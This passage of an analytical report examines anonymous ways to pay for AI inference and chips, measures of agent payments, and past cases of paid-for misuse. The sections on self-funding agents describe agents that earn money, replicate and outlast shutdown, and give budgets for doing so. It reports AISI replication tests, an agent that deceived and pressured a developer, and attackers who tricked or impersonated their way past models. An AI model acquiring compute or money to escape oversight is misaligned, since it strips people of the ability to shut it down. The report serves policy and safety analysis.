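The penalty therefore falls on the operator. If an organisation keeps sending high-risk requests after a warning, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends its access to the model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* adds that suspicious activity can lead to a temporary suspension of the whole organisation if it hasn't given its users separate identifiers. One reckless buyer could thus put a node out of business, so its operator has a reason to filter requests or, if dishonest, to keep spare accounts. Anthropic reports that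 one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those Anthropic closed.

Rate limits have a similar weakness. A developer can limit how much an account uses, and so how much a node sells, but one buyer may use a large share of one node's allowance or buy from several nodes.

Resale terms are easier to enforce against nodes that advertise openly. The developer can pay a node to answer a distinctive question, look for the question in its own records, and close the account that sent it. With eight or nine Routstr nodes to test, this wouldn't take long. Buyers would lose at most their balance with the node, and could spend their other ecash elsewhere.

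Control is strongest over the models that developers restrict most. OpenAI requires separate approval for its specialist cybersecurity models, and the approval applies only to a particular person or service, organisation and project. An approved customer could secretly resell access, but would risk losing the approval, which is much harder to replace than an ordinary account.

### Resale without ecash

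A larger trade in resold access uses ordinary payments. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated "shadow APIs", services that sell indirect access to well-known models and get around the developers' regional restrictions. They started from code published with academic papers, searched for other projects that used the same services, and found 17 services used in 187 papers. Individuals without transparent identities ran 15 of the 17. Only one service had a valid company registration, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

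Buyers typically pay these sellers through an individual's Alipay or WeChat account, so the payment company knows who the buyers are. Resale alone still hides them from the model's developer. Ecash also hides them from the reseller, which matters mainly if the reseller keeps records or an investigator can make it hand them over.

Buyers of resold access also risk getting the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues sent test questions to 24 endpoints, each a connection to one model at one service, and compared the answers with the typical answers of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this fingerprint test, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through the official service but about 37 per cent through the resellers. A fingerprint can't prove which model gave an answer,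 and the tests covered only three of the 17 services, so the failure rate may not hold for other resellers.

An anonymous buyer who is given a cheaper model than the one advertised has nobody to complain to. Routstr's specifications include "mystery shopping", in which testers buy answers to check that nodes supply the models they advertise. This might deter crude substitution, but a node could give suspected testers better service than other customers.

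The reseller can also read and keep everything that passes through it. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises a report by the think tank ChinaTalk on resellers who serve developers in China. Some reportedly sell access to Anthropic's models for as little as a tenth of the usual price, and resellers also harvest users' requests and sell the records. ChinaTalk relied largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, but any reseller has an incentive to do the same, however the buyer pays. The woman with questions about her illness might hide her name from OpenAI by using a node, but she would show her questions to a stranger as well as to OpenAI.

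### Models that buyers run themselves

When a Routstr node runs an open-weight model, the model's developer can no longer see the questions or cut anyone off, but the node's operator can. A buyer who rents chips and runs the model personally has no such intermediary. The company that owns the chips can see that a customer is using them and can switch them off, but it doesn't normally read the model's output. The buyer can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

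The developer of a closed model can demand identification from buyers and withdraw access as soon as it notices misuse. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't recall the copies, so only the seller of the chips could check who is running it.

Renting eight H100s at an illustrative 2.50 dollars per chip-hour costs 20 dollars an hour, even when they are idle. Someone with a few dozen questions would pay much less at a node, because its customers share the cost of the chips. Renting makes sense for a buyer who has enough work to keep the chips busy, or who particularly wants nobody else to see the work.

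### Payments without accounts at Google and Amazon

Large technology companies have also started to support purchases without an account, but these involve more identification than "without an account" suggests. In May 2026, the Solana Foundation (2026), which supports the Solana blockchain, launched Pay.sh with Google Cloud. An AI agent can use it to pay per request, in stablecoins, for Google's Gemini models and data services. The agent's user doesn't need a Google account, because the payment serves as the credential.

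Pay.sh is a proxy, like a Routstr node. According to The Block's *Google Cloud, Solana Foundation roll out new pay-as-you-go system for AI agents*, it authenticates the agent's request and modifies it before passing it to Google's systems. It also applies rate limits and access controls, and pays the providers in ordinary money. The Solana Foundation's announcement doesn't specify who holds the Google account behind the proxy. But Google helped design the service, so it has agreed to the arrangement and knows whom it is dealing with, unlike OpenAI with a Routstr node.

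A Pay.sh user may be less anonymous than a Routstr buyer. People can fund their Pay.sh wallets with a credit card, whose issuer knows who they are, or with stablecoins, which an investigator may be able to trace to an exchange. The proxy can recognise a returning wallet and limit or block it, though a buyer can easily create another. Pay.sh also lists more than 50 other services, for web search, blockchain data, online shopping, email and telephone calls. Each seller may have its own rules about who can use its service.

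Amazon's payment service for agents identifies someone earlier. AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) describes the service, which is for software developers who build agents on Amazon's cloud. The developer connects a wallet from Coinbase or Privy, which is owned by the payments company Stripe, and sets a spending limit for each session. Amazon's software then makes x402 payments for the agent. End users can fund the wallets with stablecoins or a debit card, according to Verdict, and must authorise an agent before it can spend.

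Amazon made AgentCore payments generally available in August 2026. AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) adds that the service keeps records of what agents do and supports an x402 option called "upto", in which the buyer approves a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. The seller can therefore charge for an answer whose length isn't known in advance without having to refund an overpayment.

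The sale looks anonymous to the seller, which has no account for the agent and may see only a wallet's address. But the agent's developer is a customer of Amazon, which ordinarily has contact and card details for each account. An investigator looking into a suspicious payment could ask the wallet company and Amazon whose agent made it.

| Route | Who may be able to identify the buyer | Whom the model's developer knows |
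|---|---|---|
| Routstr node that resells a closed model | An exchange that sold the bitcoin, but it can't link the buyer to the purchase | The node's operator |
| Routstr node that runs an open-weight model | The same exchange, with the same limitation | Nobody |
| Shadow API | The payment company, and perhaps the reseller | The holder of the reseller's account, who may have given false details |
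| Open-weight model on rented chips | The chip seller, if it checks | Nobody |
| Gemini through Pay.sh | A card issuer, or an exchange that supplied the stablecoins | The holder of the Google account behind the proxy |
| Inference bought by an agent on Amazon's service | Amazon and the wallet company, for the agent's developer; a card issuer, for a user who funds the wallet by card | Possibly only a wallet address |

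### What the money buys

*The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research company SemiAnalysis, gives a realistic price for inference with capable models. The company had used billions of tokens in a week, at an average of about five dollars per million. At that price, ten dollars buys two million tokens, or about 1.5 million English words, counting both the text the model reads and the text it writes. Small models cost far less, and Owlrun's example model costs six cents per million output tokens.

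Chip prices vary more. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an index price of $2.82 per H100-hour, and a range of $2.10 to $2.70 for one-year contracts in April 2026. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) puts most short-term rentals of a single chip between $2 and $7 an hour. The table uses $2.50.

| Sum | Inference at $5 per million tokens | H100s at $2.50 per chip-hour | Anonymous purchase |
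|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2 million tokens | 4 chip-hours, or eight chips for half an hour | Easy for inference |
| $1,000 | 200 million tokens | 400 chip-hours, or eight chips for about two days | Plausible for inference; possible for chips if a seller has spare ones |
| $100,000 | 20 billion tokens | 40,000 chip-hours, or eight chips for nearly seven months | Unlikely in a single order |

Ten dollars is enough for some kinds of misuse. For example, generating a thousand fraudulent letters of 500 tokens each would cost $2.50, unless the model refused the request.

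A buyer could spend a thousand dollars on inference in small amounts over several months without ever keeping much money at one mint or requesting an unusual amount from one node. Spending it all in a day would be easier to notice.

A thousand dollars may buy less chip time than the table suggests. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists Amazon's prepaid H100s at 5.97 dollars per chip-hour. Amazon rents these chips in machines of eight, so a thousand dollars would rent one machine for about 21 hours.

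The buyer also has to find a seller with spare chips. SemiAnalysis found that short-term H100 rentals were sold out from February to April 2026, and that some large providers no longer rented single servers. Half the providers it asked for 64 chips had none left. A provider with a queue of customers can choose those who sign long contracts, and has little reason to accept an anonymous buyer. Scarcity has therefore been an unintended control on anonymous rentals. If supply recovers, small sellers with idle chips will have more reason to accept anonymous buyers, even if the rules stay the same.

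A buyer who spent 100,000 dollars on inference in a month would use about 7,700 tokens per second continuously. That would probably exceed the capacity of a market of eight or nine nodes. Nodes that resell closed models would quickly reach their account limits, and the models' developers would notice the growth in usage. A legitimate business spending that much would do better to negotiate a discount directly with a developer, which would then know its identity.

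The same sum spent on chips would rent 760 H100s, roughly the number at the US threshold, for just over two days. Renting them for a 30-day month would cost about 1.4 million dollars:

760 × 2.50 × 24 × 30 = 1,368,000

Few sellers would take an order for 760 H100s through a web page. SemiAnalysis reports that companies rent most chips on contracts of at least six months, at privately negotiated prices, and typically pay a quarter in advance. A one-year contract for 760 H100s would cost about 16.6 million dollars, with about 4.2 million due at the start. The seller's staff would discuss dates, storage and networking with the customer, and its lenders might want to know who had promised to pay. The seller would therefore learn a company's name, though the company might be a front.

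Resale can weaken even this. SemiAnalysis has heard of renters who divide up their clusters and sublet the parts. The data centre's operator then knows its tenant but may not know the tenant's customers, just as OpenAI may not know the customers of a Routstr node.

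## Do AI agents pay their own way?

An AI agent can buy a model's answer, a web search or an hour on a server without anyone approving the purchase. A developer has usually put the money in the agent's wallet, so the purchase doesn't show that the agent earned it. Public blockchains record the amount that software spends in this way, but not how much of that software is AI. There is much less evidence about agents that support themselves, and it consists mostly of laboratory tests, a few anecdotes and arithmetic.

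### The headline count

The best-known figures come from Chainalysis, which counted x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports that the running total rose from about 1,500 in mid-2025 to more than 138 million in the third quarter of 2026. More than 87 per cent of these payments were for under 10 cents. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), an article on the same research, other blockchains bring the total to over 165 million payments, worth more than 50 million dollars. Inference is the largest category of purchase. An agent might pay 2 cents for an answer or 8 cents for a piece of code.

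Chainalysis also found that in late 2025, the median wallet made its first payment 73 days after its first deposit. By the third quarter of 2026, the wait had fallen to 18 minutes, and about 90 per cent of the active wallets in the comparison received another deposit within 30 days. This suggests that developers are paying for continuing work, not just one-off experiments, and that the agents depend on those deposits.

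Even the number of x402 payments is uncertain. The buyer's software and the seller's server exchange x402 messages off the blockchain. The blockchain records only a signed USDC transfer, which looks like any other signed USDC transfer. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) therefore treats a count of such transfers as an upper bound on x402 payments.

Ling and colleagues show that the total value of these transfers depends heavily on the definition used. On Base, they counted 140.3 million transfers of this kind, worth 772 million dollars, over the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. Counting only those that a known x402 facilitator relayed removes less than 3 per cent of the transfers but 94 per cent of the value, leaving 136.7 million transfers worth 44.1 million dollars.

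### How much of the spending comes from agents

Even a payment that did go through x402 may have nothing to do with AI. Any programmer can write a short script that pays for web requests, and its payments leave the same record as an agent's. Hodge tried to separate the two for TRM Labs, starting with 198.9 million settlements (completed transfers) since May 2025, worth $52.7 million in total.

He first removed payments that seemed unlikely to be genuine commerce: payments from an address to itself, bulk flows from only one or two payers, and sales by anyone with fewer than ten distinct buyers. This removed about half the money, leaving $25.62 million.

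Hodge then applied a permissive test and a strict one. A payer passed the permissive test if a facilitator relayed its payments, they averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied. To pass the strict test, the payer also had to keep this up for months, and either appear in a public registry of agents or pay more than one seller. The results put the agents' share of the 25.62 million dollars at between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent:

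0.006 × 25.62 million ≈ 154,000 dollars

0.075 × 25.62 million ≈ 1.92 million dollars

Both tests assume that an agent shops around, whereas a script pays the same price repeatedly. Hodge acknowledges that this may miss single-purpose agents. An agent that bought the same one-cent weather forecast every morning would fail both tests. A simple script that buys files of different sizes would wrongly pass the permissive test. The filter for small sellers might also remove real purchases, since a new seller with nine customers looks the same as one whose owner is testing the system.

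Hodge also estimates that agents spend roughly 5,000 to 11,000 dollars a month through x402. Only the strict test's total fits this range, since 154,000 dollars over the 16 months from May 2025 to early September 2026 averages about 9,600 a month. The other total, 1.92 million dollars, averages about 120,000 a month.

In late 2025, much of the buyers' spending looked like speculation in meme tokens, which are cryptocurrencies created as jokes or fads. In the first half of 2026, most of it went to a single payment contract. AI services became prominent again only in mid-2026.

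### Money that goes in circles

Ling and colleagues asked instead whether the money reached anyone independent of the payer. They had reason to doubt it, because facilitators often pay the blockchain's fees, so an operator can create millions of payments for almost nothing. They estimated that reproducing all 136.7 million settlements would cost about $355,600 in fees, which the facilitators would pay.

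The usual signs of fake trading don't help much here. Investigators look for payments that are automatic, frequent and identical in size, but an honest agent that pays a fixed price per request also makes such payments. Wallets funded from the same source normally look suspicious too, but a company that provides wallets for its customers' agents may fund them all from one account. Ling and colleagues instead checked whether payments left groups of wallets that shared a funder or had telltale similarities in their addresses.

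| Category | Meaning | Share of settlements | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or all the money stayed inside a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group, but some money left it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | The money reached someone outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

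In a November 2025 campaign, three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. In a larger case, one funder supplied 337 wallets with 40 or 50 dollars each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which collected about 416,000 dollars and returned 98 per cent of it to the funder. Ling and colleagues classified these payments as internal rather than fictitious because a little of the money went elsewhere.

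Some internal payments may reflect real business. A company that holds its customers' money might move funds between its own wallets whenever a customer buys something, and the customer would not appear on the blockchain. The unattributed payments may include fakes that the researchers couldn't connect to anyone. A model trained on human judgements flagged about 88 per cent of the payers in this category as behaving like manufactured traffic. But the people who made those judgements also had trouble telling real agents from fake customers, because the two behave alike.

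Ling and colleagues could therefore only place real commerce within a wide range, from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The lower figure covers payments to services in Coinbase's public catalogue from payers with no detectable link to those services, though the researchers may have missed some links. It leaves out sellers that don't advertise in the catalogue. The upper figure covers all payments except those that could be shown to be fictitious, so it includes every internal payment.

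The catalogue suggests that most sellers earn little. Its 25,163 offers on Base led to only 811 payment addresses. Of those, 624 had ever received a payment, and 249 had earned at least $10. Median lifetime earnings among the 624 were $3.96.

Other estimates also fall after data cleaning. Visa's *agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of about $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions. These studies cover different periods and blockchains, so their totals aren't directly comparable, but they all suggest a market that is very small in dollar terms despite a very large number of payments.

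Agentic payment volume may not be growing. Adams (2026), in *Is there an agentic payments bubble?*, reports that x402's volume fell 93 per cent in 2026. Chainalysis's total could still rise because it is cumulative. Chainalysis had already seen growth moderate in early 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*. Ling and colleagues attribute the largest swings to operators starting and stopping their own campaigns, so a steep fall in volume doesn't necessarily mean real customers left.

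### Why nobody can count ecash payments

These studies are possible only because x402 payments are public. Hodge's strict test requires a payer whose address stays the same for months, and Ling and colleagues had to find out who funded each wallet. Nobody can do the same for ecash, because it has no public ledger and its payers have no lasting address.

A mint's operator could count redeemed tokens but would learn little about purchases, because it can't tell payments from users making change, or whether a payment bought AI inference or something else. The same money may also be swapped several times in a day and counted each time. If a mint published its old keys and signatures, as Callebtc has proposed, outsiders could add up the tokens it had issued, but they still wouldn't know what anyone bought.

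Sellers know more about their own sales. The operator of a Routstr node knows how much inference it sold and could publish the total. But a request that arrives with a payment token could come from a person, a script or an agent. The operator could guess from the wording and timing, but would have trouble telling whether many tokens came from one agent or several.

The few public signs, such as Routstr's eight or nine nodes, suggest that agents spend very little ecash on AI. But the x402 figures cover only agents whose owners don't mind a public record. An agent or owner with something to hide would have a reason to choose ecash, and would then be missing from every count.

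### Agents with nobody behind them

Almost all the agents in these figures presumably work for a person or company. Marino and Juels are more concerned with agents whose owners have lost control of them or can't be found. They argue that cryptocurrency would make harm from such agents harder to stop, which they call autonomy, and harder to trace, which they call anonymity.

An agent is autonomous, in their sense, because no bank can freeze its account or reverse its payments. In their example, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold and pay out money. The contract could keep collecting from victims after somebody switched the agent off.

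Anonymity makes it hard to find the agent and switch it off. Investigators may not realise they are looking for an AI, because its trades look like anyone else's. Researchers would then struggle to say how common such harm was or what precautions were worthwhile. The measurements of x402 support this part of the argument. Even though every payment is publicly recorded, Hodge's highest estimate of agents' spending is more than twelve times his lowest.

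Smart contracts also have what Marino and Juels call automaticity. A contract can automatically pay whoever completes a task, so a supplier need not trust the buyer or know that it is an AI. Suppliers of compute might accept work on these terms in good faith.

Two incidents they cite show how hard it is to recover money an agent has sent. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone 100 dollars' worth of a token but sent 450,000 dollars' worth. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending about 100,000 dollars in cryptocurrency. The first was an error and the second a theft, and neither involved an agent escaping its owner.

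The danger also depends on the kind of money. An agent that held ecash would be more anonymous than one that held USDC, and nobody could freeze its tokens individually. But it would rely on the mint's operator to stay in business and act honestly, so it would be less autonomous in that way. A basic ecash token also can't run a pyramid scheme or pay a bounty automatically.

Marino and Juels argue that familiar cryptocurrency crimes change when agents commit them, because agents can operate at much greater scale than people and may pursue money or computing power as a step toward some other goal. When agents buy compute, the most important difference may be that the police can't arrest them or threaten them with prison, and can only take their money or stop them from running.

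They suggest precautions including spending limits, wallets that need a human's signature, and tests before release of whether an agent can learn to use cryptocurrency without being taught. The tests matter because limits and signatures work if a developer sets up the wallet, but would not restrict an agent that created another wallet for itself.

### How an agent could fund itself

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe how an agent might keep running after its developer had lost interest or died. It would do paid work online and receive the money in a cryptocurrency wallet, which it could open without proving an identity. It would pay for inference and a server from the wallet, and keep a reserve for weeks when it earned too little. Once it had enough spare money, it could rent another machine and start a copy of itself.

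The agent can support itself if its expected revenue over some period, E[R], at least equals its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Retries count as a cost because an agent also pays for failed attempts. If it spends two dollars on each attempt at a ten-dollar job and the customer accepts one attempt in five, it only breaks even, before any other costs.

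Even if the agent paid its own bills, it would not be independent. Qu and colleagues distinguish four levels. An agent at level 1 relies on a sponsor for money and accounts. At level 2, it covers its costs but runs on a particular host, and whoever controls that host can shut it down however much money it has. At level 3, it keeps copies elsewhere and survives if it can start them faster than others shut them down. At level 4, it can also revise its own methods when prices, rules or defences change.

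Sellers of compute therefore have some power over an agent even if they can't identify it. The owner of a rented server can turn it off if the agent running on it causes complaints. To reach level 3, the agent would need sellers that let it buy without an account, or open new accounts as fast as it lost old ones. Identity checks would make replacing accounts considerably slower if each identity worked only once.

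Qu and colleagues consider self-funding agents a near-term possibility, but don't claim that a fully self-sovereign one exists. The closest attempts they describe have mostly depended on issuing meme coins, and that income could disappear if fashions or a platform's rules change. They concede that supporting themselves may be too hard for agents at present, but argue that an agent doesn't need to be good at everything, or always profitable, if it can find one kind of work that pays.

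The agents they analyse pursue goals a developer set, such as making money or staying in operation, so a person started each agent even if nobody controls it later. An investigator might find that person through the first deposit into the agent's wallet or the account for its first server. If the developer used ecash and a seller that didn't ask for a name, those leads could be missing too.

### What tests show about acquiring compute

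The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested some of the necessary skills separately. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, describes 20 evaluations that cover obtaining money and compute, copying a model's parameters, installing the copy on new machines and keeping it running. AISI used simulated versions of payment companies and cloud providers where possible.

The seven models AISI tested were good at navigating compute sellers' websites, renting machines of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but failed completely at using fabricated documents to pass a simple identity check. AISI concluded that the models would have great difficulty using the traditional financial system without human help.

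Models with these strengths and weaknesses would benefit a lot from bearer payments. They could already rent a machine and send cryptocurrency, so a seller that asked only for a token would remove the step they couldn't manage. An agent that could reliably forge an identity would gain less, because it could use more ordinary payment methods.

AISI expected the failure to be temporary, because image generators had improved since it ran the test. Later results support this. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* reports that models were getting better at obtaining compute and passing identity checks. These results cover models released up to October 2025, and today's models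 are more capable.

However, AISI cautions that models had improved only in controlled environments that were simpler than the real world. A real commercial identity check may compare a document with official records or require a live video. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme also requires a physical security key, which an agent would need a person to handle. An agent might be able to arrange this, since Qu and colleagues point out that agents can already hire people online for physical tasks.

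Even agents that can acquire compute may not try to. In December 2025, AISI had no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate. More recent behaviour gives some reason for concern about deception. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 security test in which an agent invented several online identities and used them to pressure a software developer, without being instructed to deceive anyone. The agent was not trying to buy compute or pass an identity check, and the developer refused its request.

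### A monthly budget

An agent that didn't want to depend on OpenAI or Anthropic could run a large open-weight model on eight rented H100s. At 2.50 dollars per chip-hour, the price used earlier, they would cost

8 × 2.50 × 24 × 30 = 14,400 dollars a month

This is more than the 5,000 to 11,000 dollars that Hodge estimates all x402 agents spend in a month. The combined spending of the agents he could identify with reasonable confidence would rent half a server, or three-quarters of one in a good month. Under his permissive test, average spending of about 120,000 dollars a month would pay for eight servers.

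Neither figure measures what agents earn, because the money in their wallets mostly came from developers and x402 is only one way of paying. An agent's sales would be a better guide. Services in Coinbase's catalogue demonstrably received 187,861 dollars, which is about 20,100 dollars a month. An agent selling through the catalogue would need more than 70 per cent of that monthly total to pay for its chips.

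Smaller models change the result much more than cheaper chips would. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran a capable open-weight model with 27 billion parameters on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. Qu and colleagues cite MiniMax M2.5, which its developer says costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. An agent can also buy answers from a host, in which case it pays nothing while idle. The table shows each option's cost over 30 days, excluding servers, tools and transaction fees.

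| How the agent runs | Cost for 30 days | Income needed per week |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s at $2.50 per chip-hour | $14,400 | $3,360 |
| One H100 at $2.50 per hour | $1,800 | $420 |
| A model that costs $1 per hour | $720 | $168 |
| 100 million tokens from a host at $5 per million | $500 | $117 |

Qu and colleagues give the example of a developer who reported that his agent had written and published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about 200 dollars in a week. That would cover either of the two cheapest options, with little to spare, but only 6 per cent of the cost of eight H100s. This is one person's account of one week, and it doesn't show that readers or advertisers would keep paying.

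Freelance work could bring in more if the agent were reliable. At 100 dollars a job, it would need to complete 144 jobs successfully each month to pay for eight H100s. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, the leading agents completed about 2.5 per cent of the work to a professional standard. At that rate, the agent would have to attempt 5,760 jobs a month, or eight every hour, and customers would soon stop hiring it. An agent that succeeded half the time would need 288 attempts a month, fewer than ten a day. Models have improved greatly since the test, so the 2.5 per cent rate is a poor guide to what they could earn now, particularly from programming.

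If the agent succeeded half the time and its model cost a dollar an hour, it would need only about 15 attempts a month. Finding customers and getting paid would then be a bigger obstacle than its ability to do the work. Freelance sites, advertising companies and blogging platforms usually pay into an account and may ask who opened it, so an agent that can spend money anonymously may still face an identity check when it tries to earn some. It could look for customers who pay in cryptocurrency, but there are fewer of them. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady income might also discover that illegal work pays better.

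An agent could pay for its compute from a windfall instead of regular earnings. Marino and Juels describe Truth Terminal, an agent with a wallet that contained a meme token. By promoting the token, the agent raised the value of its holding to more than a million dollars. That would pay for eight H100s for almost six years, if the agent could sell the tokens without driving down their price. A developer could also give an agent a large sum at the start. Either agent would be unwise to keep that much money with an ecash mint.

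An agent might also avoid paying for compute altogether by running on machines that it, or someone else, had broken into.

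## How has misuse of AI and computing been paid for?

Many people who misuse AI don't pay for it, because they use someone else's account. Others give a false name, use a front company or run up bills they never intend to pay. Criminals who rent servers often pay in cryptocurrency, and investigators have traced some of those payments. Ecash doesn't appear in the published accounts of these cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems that ecash isn't used for misuse, because someone who buys AI anonymously and gets away with it leaves no case to study.

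### Stolen keys at Microsoft

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images. An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request to identify the account. In its *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in Virginia, Microsoft accuses a group of stealing keys from several customers and using them to generate thousands of harmful images with OpenAI's DALL·E model. Some of the images were sexual images of celebrities, made without consent. Microsoft doesn't know how the group got every key, but notes that customers sometimes leave keys in program code they publish.

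According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), creators in the group Microsoft calls Storm-2139 wrote the software, and providers adapted it and supplied it to users, often with different tiers of service and payment. Users paid the providers, not Microsoft, but Microsoft doesn't specify how.

Stricter identity checks on new customers would probably not have helped. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, already required accurate names, locations and contact details, and customers had to meet further criteria to use OpenAI's models there. The thieves took keys from customers who had passed these checks. A stolen key also hid the thieves better than paying with ecash would have, because their requests appeared to come from a legitimate business. But the business can cancel the key as soon as it notices the theft.

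Microsoft's complaint lists seven of the group's users. Four made harmful images, but the other three don't seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's terms. They may have wanted only cheap access, which they would not have got by paying full price anonymously.

The images revealed the misuse, but it took a lawsuit to find the people responsible. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants and got a court order to seize a website the group relied on. When the court unsealed the filings in January, people on the group's channels began to guess who the defendants were. One post linked a leading member's alias to a LinkedIn profile. Suspected members also emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other, and one message described a proxy with more than 3,500 users.

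In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals. It had also identified two people in the United States but didn't name them. Microsoft made its accusations in a civil lawsuit, so they aren't criminal findings.

### What AI companies have reported

AI companies' threat reports cover many more incidents, but they focus on what users did and contain little about how they paid. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used its programming tool Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded 500,000 dollars. That November, it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations. The group got Claude to help by pretending to work for a security company running defensive tests. Anthropic detected both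 on its own service and banned the accounts.

OpenAI reported in June 2025 that a Russian-speaking malware developer had signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses. The developer used each account for one conversation about a single improvement to the code, then abandoned the account. ChatGPT has a free version, so a person who works this way may never have to pay.

In its distillation cases, too, Anthropic detected the operators through their prompts. A company may still need payment records to identify who was responsible, but the threat reports seldom disclose whether those records helped.

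### Front companies for chips and cloud accounts

The largest purchases in these cases went through ordinary banks. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling AI chips. He and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, using false shipping papers to hide the chips' destination. His company received more than $50 million in bank transfers that originated in China.

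A month earlier, prosecutors had charged four people in Florida with sending chips to China through a company that called itself an estate agent but, according to the charges, never sold any property. They said $3.89 million had arrived by bank transfer from China. In both cases the banks presumably knew which company held the account, but not what it was really doing. The transfers became evidence against the defendants.

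These prosecutions concern shipments of chips. Until the export rule of November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent the same chips in other countries without breaking US law, so prosecutors had little to charge. The lack of cases about rented chips is therefore not evidence of how common such rentals were or how customers paid for them.

In a case prosecuted in Brooklyn, Charles Parks of Nebraska cheated two cloud companies out of $3.5 million worth of rented computing power in 2021 and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. According to prosecutors, he registered accounts under various names and company affiliations, persuaded the providers to raise his allowances and bill him later, and then didn't pay. He pleaded guilty, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. He could not have defrauded the providers this way if they had required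 payment in advance with bearer tokens.

### Servers for ransomware gangs

Criminals have rented servers for much longer than they have used AI models, so there is more evidence about how they rent servers. Some use "bulletproof" hosts, companies that ignore complaints about their customers and move servers when the authorities intervene. According to TRM Labs' *US, Australia, and UK Sanction Russian Cybercrime Infrastructure Supporting Ransomware*, most such hosts accept cryptocurrency and do little or no checking of customers' identities. They are the closest established counterpart to an AI seller that requires only a token from its customers.

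The United States imposed sanctions linked to Zservers, a Russian hosting provider, on 11 February 2025, according to a notice from OFAC (2025), the Treasury's sanctions office. Zservers had supplied LockBit, a ransomware group whose software encrypts victims' files until they pay. A Zservers administrator marketed the service to criminals and handled cryptocurrency transactions, CyberScoop reports. In a 2022 operation, according to Tech Monitor, Canadian authorities found that someone working with LockBit was controlling malware through an IP address leased from Zservers.

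In July 2025, the U.S. Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a hosting company based in St Petersburg. The Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* reports that Aeza hosted ransomware, password-stealing software and a Russian online drug market. Aeza leased IP addresses to criminals through a British company that the Treasury called a front. Russian police had already arrested two of Aeza's leaders over the drug market.

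The authorities published one of Aeza's cryptocurrency addresses. TRM Labs' *US Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Aeza Group* reports that the address had received more than $350,000 and regularly sent money to exchanges and payment companies. Those businesses might be able to identify who was cashing out, but not necessarily Aeza's customers.

Aeza stayed in business after the sanctions and tried to escape them by changing its name and hiding who owned its equipment. In November 2025 the United States sanctioned a front company and two successor companies. On the same day the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, another Russian host. The Record reports that they also sanctioned its director, its financial manager and an employee who allegedly collected customers' payments. TRM Labs traced more than $2 million to addresses linked to the director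 and his hosting business. An official at Britain's National Crime Agency (2025) expected the sanctions to make it harder for the host's customers to plan and profit from crimes.

TRM sells tracing services, so it has an interest in showing that tracing works. Its totals also cover only the addresses it could link to each host. Even so, the totals are small compared with the damage. A ransomware gang can demand millions from one victim, while a server costs relatively little. Anti-money-laundering systems that look for unusually large payments are therefore likely to miss payments for computing power and have a better chance of noticing the ransom.

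The clearest example of a buyer who avoided being refused comes from a provider of virtual private networks, which hide where internet traffic comes from. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* describes First VPN Service, which promised criminals that it kept no records and would not cooperate with the police. European police took down its website in May 2026. Its administrator used at least two false names to rent servers from companies that might otherwise have refused him because of complaints about his customers. The Treasury doesn't specify how he paid.

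| Case | How they got access | How they paid | What exposed the activity or the people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
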